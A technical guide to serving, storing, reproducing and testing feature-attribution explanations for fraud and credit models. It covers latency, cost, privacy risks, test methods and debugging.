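A reasonable arrangement is to use the amortised explainer for live screens and run a longer calculation for any case that leads to a formal reason or a dispute. Staff need to know which explanation they are looking at, because the two may disagree.

### Label leakage

An explanation can also make an outcome look more certain than the model's prediction does. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage. It can happen with SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and amortised explainers, because they all explain one chosen class at a time. Features that support that class get high scores and features that count against it get low ones, so someone who sees only the highest-scoring features sees a one-sided selection.

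In one illustration, a model gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The discharge note includes "denies chest pain". If the explanation highlights "chest pain" but leaves out "denies", the patient might appear to have an 80% chance.

The effect is strongest when researchers generate explanations for the true outcome, which isn't yet available in a live system. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested seven common methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. For many of the methods, a second model predicted the true outcome better from the top-ranked features than from all the features, because the selection itself revealed part of the answer. A team that uses recorded outcomes to choose which class to explain will overestimate how good its explanations are in testing. Explaining the predicted class avoids that error but can still make the prediction look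 more certain than it is.

Some amortised explainers can leak the prediction more directly. If an explainer highlights the amount for every payment it predicts is fraudulent and the currency for every other payment, the choice of feature reveals the prediction, regardless of the amount or currency. A test that scores explanations by how well they predict the output would give these explanations a perfect score.

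The researchers' alternative, FastSHAP-KL, scores a group of features by how closely the predicted probabilities of all outcomes match those from the full input. Features that preserve the model's uncertainty therefore also get credit. On average, FastSHAP-KL and similar methods did better than the other methods on the heart recordings and retinal photographs when the others explained the predicted class, but not on the discharge notes.

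For a fraud model, it is usually enough to explain the fraud score for every payment and show which features raised it and which lowered it. In the hotel example, showing only the features that raised the score would leave out the customer's long email history, the only listed feature that lowered it.

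## Fitting explanations into the serving system

A live system can return an explanation in the same response as the prediction, send it from a separate service a few seconds later, provide it on request, or deliver it in a scheduled batch. The best choice depends on when the reader needs the explanation and how many cases need one. Sending it with the prediction is the simplest design but usually the most expensive to run.

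### Explaining a payment within 200 milliseconds

Suppose a fraud model takes 20 milliseconds to score a payment, and the explanation method has to run it on 250 altered copies. One after another, the copies take 5 seconds, but the card payment has a limit of 200 milliseconds for everything. The team has several ways to cut the wait:

| Change | Time added to the payment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
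| None | 5 seconds | Misses the limit |
| Send all 250 copies in one batch | About 70 to 520 milliseconds | Same number of copies to score |
| Use nine copies | 180 milliseconds | About five times the sampling error |
| Use a tree method | Under 50 milliseconds | Works only for tree models |
| Use an amortised explainer | About 20 milliseconds, if it is as large as the model | Needs retraining with each model version |
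| Deliver the explanation later | Almost none | Arrives after the decision |

Batching means the fixed part of a call, such as the network trip, happens once per batch. If that part takes 19.8 of the 20 milliseconds, a batch of 250 takes 19.8 + 250 × 0.2, or about 70 milliseconds. If it takes 18, the batch takes 518 milliseconds and misses the limit. A team has to measure this split on its own hardware.

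Using fewer samples is a poor solution here. After the model scores the payment, 180 milliseconds remain, enough for nine copies if nothing else uses the time. The example bank's model has 87 features, so nine copies are too few to switch in each feature even once.

Batching also leaves most of the computing bill in place, because the machines still have to score 250 extra copies per payment. At 20 milliseconds a call, one machine could just about score the bank's 4.2 million daily payments. The cost of explaining them depends mainly on how many the bank chooses to explain:

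| Payments explained | Number a day | Machine time a day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 million | 243 machines running all day |
| Flagged | 3,900 | 5.4 hours on one machine |
| Disputed or under review, at 2–5% of those flagged | About 80 to 195 | 7 to 16 minutes on one machine |

Explaining fewer cases saves far more than most changes of method, and it doesn't make any explanation less accurate.

Teams also need to measure how long the slowest explanations take, not just the average. If one explanation in a hundred takes too long, 42,000 of the bank's payments a day will exceed the time limit.

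### Four ways to deliver an explanation

A serving system can return a score and its attributions in response to a single request. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes a live service in which the explainer calls the model for predictions, calculates the attributions and returns both. *MLFlow Deployment with Explanations*, a Microsoft sample notebook, wraps a model so that its ordinary prediction function also returns attributions. Because the prediction and explanation are computed in the same request, the explanation can use exactly the feature values and model version that produced the score.

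Every customer then has to wait for the explainer, and a fault in it can block payments. The team should give the explainer its own time limit, after which the system returns the score alone and queues the case. The system can also explain only some requests. AWS customers can set a filter that selects which records to explain, and a single request can override it, according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*. Returning the explanation with the score suits fast methods and systems that act on the explanation immediately, such as a checkout that chooses an identity check based on which feature raised the score.

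In a parallel service, the model returns the score at once and places a message on a queue. The explainer picks up the message, calculates the explanation and saves it under the payment's number. The firm has to run the queue and a results store, but it needs fewer explainer machines because explanations can wait during short bursts of traffic. The message must contain the feature values and the model version. If it contains only the payment's number, the explainer has to look up values that may already have changed. A backlog is the other common problem, so an analyst's screen should show when an explanation is still pending. This arrangement suits review queues because analysts rarely open a case within five seconds.

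On-demand explanation starts when someone disputes a decision or opens an inquiry. The service retrieves the saved features, loads the model that was live at the time and computes the explanation. This approach uses the least computing power but requires the most careful record-keeping, since one missing model file can make thousands of old decisions impossible to explain. Demand can also surge after a widely reported mistake. On-demand explanation works well for disputes, where the reader can wait minutes or days.

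A scheduled batch job reads a day's logged decisions, explains them together and writes the results to a table. Each explanation costs less because the machines work on full batches, often at quiet times. But nobody can see an explanation until the job finishes, and a failed job can leave a whole day's decisions unexplained. The job can also load a newer model than the one that made the decisions, unless it is configured to use a specific version. Batch jobs suit monitoring, audits and letters that go out days later. Uber runs its explanations this way.

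Most organisations will need a combination. For a representative bank profile, Mestre and colleagues recommend calculating Shapley values for every payment as it arrives, counterfactuals only for disputes and analyst review, and a set of rules approximating the whole model once a week. They estimate under 50 milliseconds for Shapley values and about 100 milliseconds for a counterfactual, but these are typical running times for the methods, and nobody has shown that the design works in a real bank.

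Two parts of the plan seem unnecessarily strict. The Shapley values could take up to a quarter of the 200-millisecond limit, but the decision to block a payment doesn't depend on them, so moving them to a queue would free that time. Counterfactuals for disputes don't need to meet the limit, because a cardholder can dispute a payment only after the bank has blocked it.

### Published designs

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general architecture for systems that let people explore explanations interactively. It has separate services for the user interface, the explanations, the models and the data. A fifth component routes requests between them, determines whether a calculation runs immediately or in the background, reuses stored results, controls access and keeps logs. Because the services communicate in fixed formats, a team can replace an explanation method without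 rebuilding the user interface.

The architecture starts from what a user wants to do. Comparing two cases, for example, requires saved versions of the models and data. Testing a what-if change requires a new calculation within about one second. Labarta and colleagues take this limit from human-computer interaction research as the longest wait that doesn't interrupt a person's thinking. The five-second calculation above would therefore work for an analyst who opens a finished explanation but be too slow for one who wants to try different amounts.

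Labarta and colleagues built one system to this design, an image-model inspection tool called SemanticLens. It prepares the visualisations that are slow to produce in advance, so a search only has to compare the user's words with stored results. They haven't measured the architecture under realistic load or tested whether it helps other developers, so their account is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that the design works.

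*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026) describes a system that saves time by reusing explanations. It serves models on small devices, such as cameras that inspect factory parts. When a device requests an explanation, a nearby server searches up to 1,000 stored explanations for one that came from a similar input with the same prediction. If it finds a match, it returns that explanation. If the model has changed since the explanation was stored, the server first runs the model on 15 altered copies of the input to check that the explanation still fits.

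The average response took 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for the best alternative. The server found a reusable explanation for 72% of requests. Without stored explanations, responses took 86% longer, or about 78 milliseconds, so the advantage over the alternative came from reuse. The system's explanations matched the models slightly less well than new ones calculated in the cloud, with fidelity scores of 0.923 and 0.945 respectively. The system is best regarded as a prototype because Singh and Roy report 24-hour experiments, although they call their three test settings real-world deployments.

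Reusing explanations makes sense when a camera detects the same kind of scratch on thousands of parts. It is a bad way to explain a decision about a person, because the explanation was calculated for somebody else. Two refused applicants can have similar records overall but different main reasons for refusal. Singh and Roy accept that their system may not suit uses where every prediction needs its own explanation.

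### How much to store

Consider a firm that makes 10 million decisions a day using 200 features. If each attribution takes four bytes, storing all of them takes:

10,000,000 × 200 × 4 bytes = 8 GB a day

That is about 2.9 TB a year before backups. The firm could instead keep only five features per decision, with two bytes for each feature's code and four for its attribution. Each decision then takes 30 bytes, for a total of 300 MB a day or about 110 GB a year.

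The shorter record leaves out 195 contributions, but their total is easy to preserve. Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* describes a database command that returns the five largest contributions by default, along with the model's output and the baseline output. Subtracting the baseline output and the five contributions from the model's output gives the total of the omitted contributions.

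The Google command ranks contributions by size regardless of sign, so if three of an applicant's top five helped them, the record contains only two reasons for the refusal. The command also explains whichever label the model predicted, so a positive number can support "fraud" in one row and "legitimate" in the next.

A better rule is to keep every attribution for decisions that people are likely to question and a short record for the rest. Storing all 87 attributions for each of the bank's 3,900 flagged payments would take only 1.4 MB a day. The feature values take more space, another 8 GB a day in the 200-feature example, and the firm can't drop them if it wants to reproduce its explanations.

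### Reproducing an explanation months later

Someone who reruns an old explanation needs everything that went into the original calculation:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model file and version, including any calibration | The explanation describes a model that didn't make the decision |
| Feature values as served | The explanation describes the person's current circumstances |
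| Baseline or background cases | A different feature can become the main reason |
| Method settings | The calculation may explain a different output or use too few steps |
| Random seed | A sampling method gives different numbers |
| Code and library versions | An update can change the calculation, as XGBoost's did in version 3.3.0 |

Feature values cause the least obvious errors. Suppose the refused loan applicant from the earlier example asks for an explanation a year later. The applicant has cut credit utilisation from 80% to 40% and now has four years of credit history instead of three, but both missed payments are still on record. The lender still compares them with the applicant just above the pass mark, who scores 638:

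| | Features at the time of refusal | Features a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −15 | +45 |
| Missed payments | −115 | −95 |
| Years of history | −2 | 0 |
| Score | 506 | 588 |

The second column shows card use helping the applicant, although it counted against them at the time of the refusal. The completeness test can't detect this error because the new contributions also add up correctly, to 50 points below the baseline, which gives a score of 588 that the lender never used.

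Rebuilding a model's past inputs from a database is risky. If a payment made on 3 March reaches the database on 5 March, a later query for the customer's record as of 4 March may include a payment that the model never received. The firm should save the exact numbers that the model received, including any that the software filled in for missing values.

The settings can also vary from request to request. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for live explanations, a caller can replace the usual baseline or increase the number of steps, so a record of the defaults alone may be wrong. An endpoint, the address that receives requests, can also divide traffic among several model versions. Unless the caller names a version, an explanation request may go to a different version from the one that produced the decision. The response identifies the model that handled the request, and the firm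 should save that identifier with the explanation.

Even with complete records, a rerun may differ slightly from the original if the hardware or the division of work among machines has changed. A change from −115 to −114.9 doesn't matter, but a change in the order of the main reasons does. The firm should therefore also save the original explanation and use the rerun to check it.

### What the cloud platforms offer

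Cloud companies have sold several of these arrangements as ready-made services, but two of the main ones are closing or no longer accept new customers:

| Service | Live explanations | Batch explanations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS SageMaker Clarify | Yes | Yes | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026 |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Yes | Yes | Shuts down on 16 March 2027 |
| Google BigQuery ML | Only by deploying the model elsewhere | Yes, through database queries | In service |
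| Azure Responsible AI dashboard | No | Yes, during model development | In service |

AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises teams to use the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify runs on. Google Cloud also suggests SHAP, along with LIME. The replacements AWS describes run in notebooks and scheduled jobs, so a team that wants live explanations will have to build that part itself. Existing Clarify customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

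To explain predictions in batches, Clarify reads a dataset from storage and can start a temporary copy of the model, according to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*. It collects predictions, calculates attributions, deletes the copy and saves the results as files. The copy keeps the extra traffic away from the live model. Google Cloud's Vertex supports feature attributions for both live and batch predictions, but similar examples only for live ones. Results exported as CSV files don't include explanations, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*.

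The same model can also have different explanations in two parts of the same cloud. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* lists exact TreeSHAP for tree models inside the database but sampled Shapley values for the same models at a live endpoint. An overnight report and an analyst's screen could therefore show different explanations for the same payment, even with the same features and model version.

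Microsoft describes its dashboard as a tool for exploring explanations at training time. For tabular models, it trains a second model to imitate the first and explains that second model, so the accuracy of the explanations depends on how closely the two match. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* describes an older Azure toolkit that could deploy an explainer alongside a live model. Microsoft's *Use Azure Machine Learning studio to deploy models trained in the designer* gives 30 June 2026 as the date support for that toolkit ends.

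These closures affect old explanations too. A bank that relies on Vertex to rerun explanations will be unable to rerun one from 2026 in 2028. Before the service closes, the bank should save the results and settings and check that it can reproduce a sample with its own software.

### What explanations can give away

Attributions can reveal a model's formula. In the credit example, years of history contributed −14 points compared with an average applicant, who had seven more years, so each year is worth 2 points (−14 ÷ −7). Someone who knew the general form of the formula and both baselines could recover every weight from the two explanations of that one refusal.

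Larger models take more work to copy, but explanations still help an attacker. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that an attacker who receives gradients needs far fewer queries than one who receives only predictions. Counterfactuals also help, because each one marks a point close to where the model's decision changes. They are directly useful to criminals too, since a thief who learns that a payment under £120 would have gone through can keep the next payment below that amount.

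Attributions can also reveal personal data. An employee who isn't allowed to see an applicant's credit history but knows the formula can work out from an attribution of −14 that the history is three years long, seven years below average. Stored attributions therefore need the same protection as the features. Reused explanations carry a similar risk because they come from another person's case, and Singh and Roy recommend encryption where privacy matters.

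Explanations can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, for example, the model was trained only on patients with a particular disease. Models often behave differently on records they were trained on, and attributions can reflect that difference. Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested attacks that exploit this in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021). Gradient-based attributions revealed some information about membership in the training data, while methods that average over altered copies of the input revealed much less. Explanations that show influential training examples carry the most obvious risk, because they can expose the records themselves.

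The usual protection is to give each reader only the detail they need. Labarta and colleagues propose full access for developers, selected explanations for end users and limits on how often anyone can send requests. A customer might see two or three reasons in words, while an analyst sees rounded numbers and an engineer sees everything. Outsiders shouldn't be able to choose the baseline, request unlimited what-if results or browse real training cases.

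These limits slow attacks but don't rule them out. Rounding to the nearest ten would turn −14 into −10, but someone who collected enough explanations could still narrow down the weight. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, so the firm should watch for long series of nearly identical cases as well as count requests per user. Where the law requires reasons, the firm can't withhold them, so it should protect the model by restricting repeated applications and what-if queries instead of making the reasons vaguer.

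## Testing explanations before and after release

A bank can check a fraud score by waiting to see whether the payment turns out to be fraudulent, but nothing that happens later will show whether an explanation of the score was correct. For example, the bank can't use the outcome to confirm that the cards seen on the hotel's connection added 38 points. Engineers can't read the correct explanation directly from the model either, which is why they need an explanation method.

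Agreement with experts and agreement between explanation methods are poor tests of whether an explanation is correct. Katakam calls both checks circular. There is no standard score to use instead. In 2021, Verma and Dickerson wrote that companies measured several properties of explanations but had no agreed metric or benchmark.

A team therefore has to run several tests, each for a different kind of fault. The simplest ones should come first, since there is little point in studying the effects of retraining if the explanation's arithmetic is wrong.

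### Arithmetic

The cheapest check is the completeness test, which is simple arithmetic. The refused loan applicant scored 506 and the applicant just above the pass mark scored 638, so the contributions must total −132. When the total is wrong, the pattern of errors often points to the cause:

| What the team sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same error in every case | The stored baseline output comes from other background data or an older model |
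| Totals of 1 or 2 where the score differs by 100 | The software is explaining log-odds instead of points |
| Errors that shrink as the number of steps grows | Integrated gradients has too few steps |
| Large errors in models with very deep trees | Rounding |
| Errors only in cases with missing values or new categories | The explainer and the live model fill gaps differently |

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing the number of steps for integrated gradients by checking how closely the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. It is safer to check that the individual attributions stop changing as the number of steps increases.

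One test checks whether the feature attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline. Passing it doesn't show that the attributions are accurate if they come from KernelSHAP or from an amortised explainer that adjusts its attributions to match the required total, because both methods force the sum to be correct. The test doesn't apply to LIME, whose attributions don't have to sum to that difference.

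### Repeatability

The next test is to explain the same case several times with different random seeds. An exact method should return the same numbers apart from rounding, but a sampling method will return slightly different ones, so the team needs to check whether the main reasons change.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the example of Alice, whose loan application a model rejects with high confidence. One SHAP run attributes the rejection to the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another run on the same model and application attributes it to her savings, current account and credit history.

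In one study, researchers ran KernelSHAP five times per case with 100 background cases, a common sample size. For a neural network trained on a large public credit dataset, the leading feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. A team therefore has to measure repeatability on its own data.

A test that compares explanations across runs also has to compare the order of the features, not just their values, because a small change can swap two features with similar values. On a large credit dataset, a standard distance measure flagged almost no pairs of runs as unusually different, while comparing the top three features flagged between 10% and 65% of pairs, depending on the model and sampling method.

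Fixing the random seed hides this problem without solving it. Alice would get the same reasons every time, but another seed would have given her different ones. Summarising the background data as a few typical cases can mislead in a similar way. This made repeated runs much more consistent, but for a decision tree, 89% of the explanations had a markedly different top three from explanations that used all the training data, compared with 6% for random samples of 100 cases.

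If the two leading reasons are closer together than the variation between runs, the team should take more samples. If the reasons are still too close to separate, the team should treat them as tied.

### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical applicants should usually get nearly identical explanations. If the refused applicant's credit utilisation rises from 80% to 81%, the score falls from 506 to 504. With the applicant just above the pass mark as the baseline, the attribution for utilisation changes from −15 to −16.5 and the attribution for missed payments from −115 to −115.5. A method that ranked utilisation first after such a small change would fail this test.

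But sometimes the explanation should change. A tree might split at 80.5% utilisation, so a tiny increase past that point could change the output sharply. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that many tests of this kind assume the model treats inputs as similar whenever their numbers are close. It proposes comparing inputs that produce similar outputs.

One practical test is to make small changes to a case, discard any that move the score noticeably, and compare the explanations of the rest. The changes must produce cases that could occur, so a count of missed payments can't change from 2 to 2.01. Engineers should still check by hand any cases where the explanations differ substantially, since a model can compute the same score in different ways and the explanations may be right to differ.

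### Retraining

Explanations can also change when a team retrains a model on the same data. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally accurate. Credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of them and second in the other four. The feature that ranked fifth on average, the amount paid in August, ranged from fourth to ninth, and one feature in the middle of the list ranged from 15th to 61st.

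Lin and Wang's summary statistic for agreement was 0.98 out of 1, but it covers all 79 features, including many that were always near the bottom. The variation in fourth and fifth place matters more to a lender that states four or five reasons. These rankings also average over all customers, so the reasons for a single refusal could vary more. Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender gives customers a reason whose rank is unstable.

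Explanations of neural networks may change more after retraining than explanations of tree ensembles. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared lists of the top five features after repeated retraining, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. Two lists that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. Two kinds of tree ensemble averaged 0.80 and 0.76, while a neural network averaged 0.38. Comparisons between different kinds of model trained for the same task averaged 0.44. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise reports that models whose predictions agree can have different SHAP explanations.

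If August and September balances carry much the same information, one model may rely on August and the next on September. Both explanations can be right, so a difference between them isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data and found that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. Averaging attributions over many models gives steadier rankings. *RoSHAP* (2026) takes a related approach, repeatedly resampling the data and favouring features that are consistently important.

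Averages are useful for deciding which features generally matter, but to explain why an applicant was refused, the lender has to use the model that produced that decision. If retraining keeps swapping two closely related features, the lender can group them as described earlier.

### Random weights

An explanation of a neural network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step, they explained the same images again. An explanation that stays the same after all the weights have been replaced can't have been describing what the network learned.

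Plain gradients changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. Its pictures resembled those from an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using the network.

In one example using integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The outline survived because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Similarly, a payment amount far above the baseline can get a large attribution from almost any network. The team should therefore compare the signs of the attributions as well as their sizes.

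Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that they could only memorise the answers. Explanations from these networks should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. This version of the test also works for tree models, which have no layers of weights to randomise.

Later researchers complicated these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients is sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed the check. A published pass or fail on photographs is therefore a weak guide to how a method will behave on loan applications.

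Randomising the live model's weights is not a suitable test for an amortised explainer, because the explainer's rankings will barely change. The team should instead compare the explainer's output with the result of a long calculation.

### Removing the top features

A removal test changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output moves. For the refused applicant, replacing one feature at a time with the value from the applicant just above the pass mark gives:

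| Feature replaced | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 626 | +120 |
| Utilisation | 526 | +20 |
| Years of history | 508 | +2 |

This matches the order of the attributions. If an explanation had put years of history first, the two-point change would have exposed it.

The test can mislead when the altered inputs are very different from the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

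Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked features from the training and test data, trains new models from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were useful. Without retraining, a ranking that put the useless features first made accuracy fall quickly, so it looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed, which showed that the ranking was bad.

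ROAR found that gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better on photographs than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combined estimates from many noisy copies of each image did much better.

But ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one that made the decision. If the team removes August's balance, the retrained model can use September's instead, and accuracy may not fall even though the original model relied heavily on August's. Katakam ran ROAR on public income data and found that for four of five methods, removing the top 5–10% of features briefly made the retrained model slightly more accurate.

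Newer versions fix only some of the problems. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD avoids retraining by filling in the removed parts, after its developers found that the shape of the removed area could reveal the answer. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry explanations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the replacement value affects scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the network may process the altered image differently from the original, so even a large change in output doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

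To test an explanation of a decision about one person, a team should replace feature values in the live model's input without retraining the model. The replacement values should come from real cases, and grouped features should change together. The team should also replace features in random order as a control. An explanation method has to beat that control, but a narrow win over another method means little because the test favours methods that handle missing features the way the test does.

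### Uber's comparison

Uber used a removal test to help justify its choice of integrated gradients. Its engineers altered the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much worse the model performed. They report that, in both regression and classification tasks, altering the features picked by integrated gradients hurt performance more than altering those picked by SHAP, LIME or XGBoost's built-in feature importance.

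Uber published no figures, so readers can't tell how much better integrated gradients did than the other methods. It also didn't name the datasets, describe how it altered the features, give the settings for the other methods, or say whether it retrained the models or included a random control. Any of these could affect the result. XGBoost's feature importance describes an XGBoost model, so unless Uber's test included such models, that ranking came from a different model than the one being tested.

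The result may well be right for Uber's models, and it is good evidence that Uber tested its choice before building a platform around it. But it gives other firms little reason to skip their own tests.

### Data with known answers

Researchers can test explanations on artificial data, where they know the right explanation because they chose which features affect the outcome. Katakam's 2026 benchmark, the source of the earlier LIME figures, did this with three tasks. Each had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome that a neural network was trained to predict. The benchmark compared five explanation methods, including a new one called AGOP-IxG, which filters out gradient patterns that are weak across the training data.

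No method was best on every measure and task. When outcomes depended on simple weighted sums, LIME was best at picking out the important features, narrowly ahead of AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG effectively tied with SHAP when the relationships were curved, and was best when features acted in combination. Integrated gradients was behind SHAP on all three tasks, with 69%, 44% and 46% of its top choices correct. This is another reason not to generalise from Uber's result.

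AGOP-IxG did best on the other measures, including how little credit it gave to irrelevant features, but it did not lead in the ROAR tests on real data. Integrated gradients came first on the income data, where AGOP-IxG came last, and LIME came first on the credit card data. All five methods scored similarly.

The artificial tasks also have a weakness, because they score explanations against the formula that produced the data rather than the network being explained. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so they may have used some irrelevant features. If they did, a faithful explanation would include those features and score lower as a result. The answer counted as correct on those tasks was also a gradient multiplied by the feature's value, which is closer to what gradient methods calculate than to a Shapley value.

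A team can avoid both problems by testing its explanation service with a known formula in place of the model. For example, it could use the worked credit formula, leave everything else unchanged and submit the refused applicant. The service should return −15 for utilisation, −115 for missed payments and −2 for history. If it returns −87.5, −47.5 and −14, it is using the average applicant as the baseline, a mistake the arithmetic test would miss. The formula test shows that the software and settings work, but not that a sampling method will be accurate on a much larger model.

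### When methods disagree

Two methods can both pass these tests and still disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements. The interviewees mostly cared whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one thought it made no sense to compare the raw numbers from different methods.

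Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four public datasets. On news articles, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both methods for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when scoring regions of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and a smoothed gradient method had almost no correlation when scoring single pixels. Random sampling is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because the researchers generally used enough samples for the results to stabilize.

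They also asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations of a model's prediction about reoffending. When KernelSHAP was one of the conflicting methods, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory behind it or was more recent, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that people usually use LIME and SHAP for tabular data. None of these reasons shows which explanation better describes how the model made its prediction.

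The paper's best-known figure, 86%, comes from only 14 people. Twelve of them described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements at work, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

More recent work treats many disagreements between explanations as differences in what the methods measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which mathematical properties one prefers, and it recommends reporting each explanation's assumptions. The loan refusal in the worked example has two correct explanations because it has two baselines. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

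When two methods disagree, a team should first check that they explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way. It should then increase the number of samples or steps. If the methods still disagree and are supposed to calculate the same quantity, at least one has a fault. If they calculate different quantities, the team should keep the one that calculates what the reader needs to know. Averaging them would produce a number that measures neither quantity. The team should choose the method, like the baseline, before it sees the results.

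A firm can make its model's explanations look harmless while barely changing the model's decisions. Outside auditors therefore need to test the model on cases they choose, rather than rely on explanations the firm supplies.

### A release checklist

No standard sets pass marks for these tests. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points for a credit model that scores in points, and a team should adjust them before it sees the results:

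| Test | Cases | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known formula | A few worked by hand | Every attribution correct, apart from rounding or a stated sampling error |
| Arithmetic | Every explanation | Total within 0.1 points |
| Repeatability | 300, five runs each | Same main reason in all five runs for 95% of cases |
| Small input changes | The same 300 | Same main reason in 95% of cases where the score moves by less than a point |
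| Random weights or shuffled labels | 100 | Signed attributions show little correlation with the originals |
| Removal | The same 300 | Clearly larger change than removing features in random order |
| Fast explainer against a long calculation | 300 refused or flagged | Same main reason in 95% of cases |

A failure rate of 5% may be acceptable for explanations shown on an analyst's screen. Refusal letters need the longer calculation, and the lender should hold any letter whose main reason is still unstable afterwards. If 300 randomly chosen test cases all pass, the team can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, but if only 30 are tested and all pass, the rate could still be almost 10%.

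Explanations that pass every test may still not help anyone. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that common automatic scores for image explanations correlated poorly with how accurately people performed when using the explanations.

The team should also keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 cases with their approved explanations and rerun them before every release. Uber lists this kind of regression testing among the uses of its system. The set should include ordinary cases, cases close to the threshold, missing values, new categories and past complaints. If only the software has changed, for example in an upgrade to XGBoost 3.3.0, exact attributions should stay the same apart from rounding. If the model has changed, some explanations should change, so somebody needs to review each case with a new main reason, especially if its score has stayed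 the same.

After release, the service can check the arithmetic of every explanation with very little computation. A daily job can also rerun a random sample of explained cases with a longer calculation and record how often the main reason differs. Refused and flagged cases need their own sample. The job should also count missing and late explanations, because a system that skips difficult cases will otherwise look more accurate than it is. The team should separately monitor changes in which features the model relies on, known as attribution drift. If the daily check fails, the team should switch to the slower method or withhold explanations until it finds the cause, and then review the explanations already sent.

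## Using explanations to debug and monitor models

Once a model is deployed, engineers generate explanations for individual predictions that look wrong, and they track average attributions over time to see whether the model has started to rely on different features. Both practices can reveal faults, but in controlled studies, people often miss a fault even when the explanation contains the evidence.

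### From one bad prediction to its cause

Suppose the hotel guest complains about the blocked payment, and an engineer has to find out why it scored 92. With made-up figures, the investigation might go like this:

1. **Reproduce the score.** The engineer runs the saved feature values through the saved model. If the result isn't 92, the fault is probably in the serving system or the records, and explaining the model won't help yet.
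2. **Compare it with similar payments that the model got right.** The engineer explains 20 legitimate payments from hotel wifi that scored low, using the same baseline. The number of cards seen on the connection adds 38 points for the guest but only about 4 for the others. The other contributions are similar.
3. **Trace that feature to its source.** The model received a count of 60 cards in the past hour, but the raw payment log shows six. A software update the day before had started counting every retry as a new card.
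4. **Confirm the cause.** The engineer changes 60 to 6 and runs the model again. The score falls to 57, which is below the threshold. It falls by 35 points rather than 38 because an attribution doesn't predict the effect of a change.
5. **Look for other cases.** The engineer recalculates the count for every payment since the update and lists the decisions that would have been different.

If the log had also shown 60 cards, the feature would have been correct and the engineer would have had to examine the training data, which might have contained few legitimate payments from hotels. The engineer could add more, retrain the model and test it on payments that neither version had seen. Retraining alone can change scores and explanations, so the engineer should also retrain a copy without the extra payments for comparison.

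The last step is easy to skip once the original complaint is resolved. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) found that developers needed to see groups of similar errors, since one wrong case is unlikely to be the only one.

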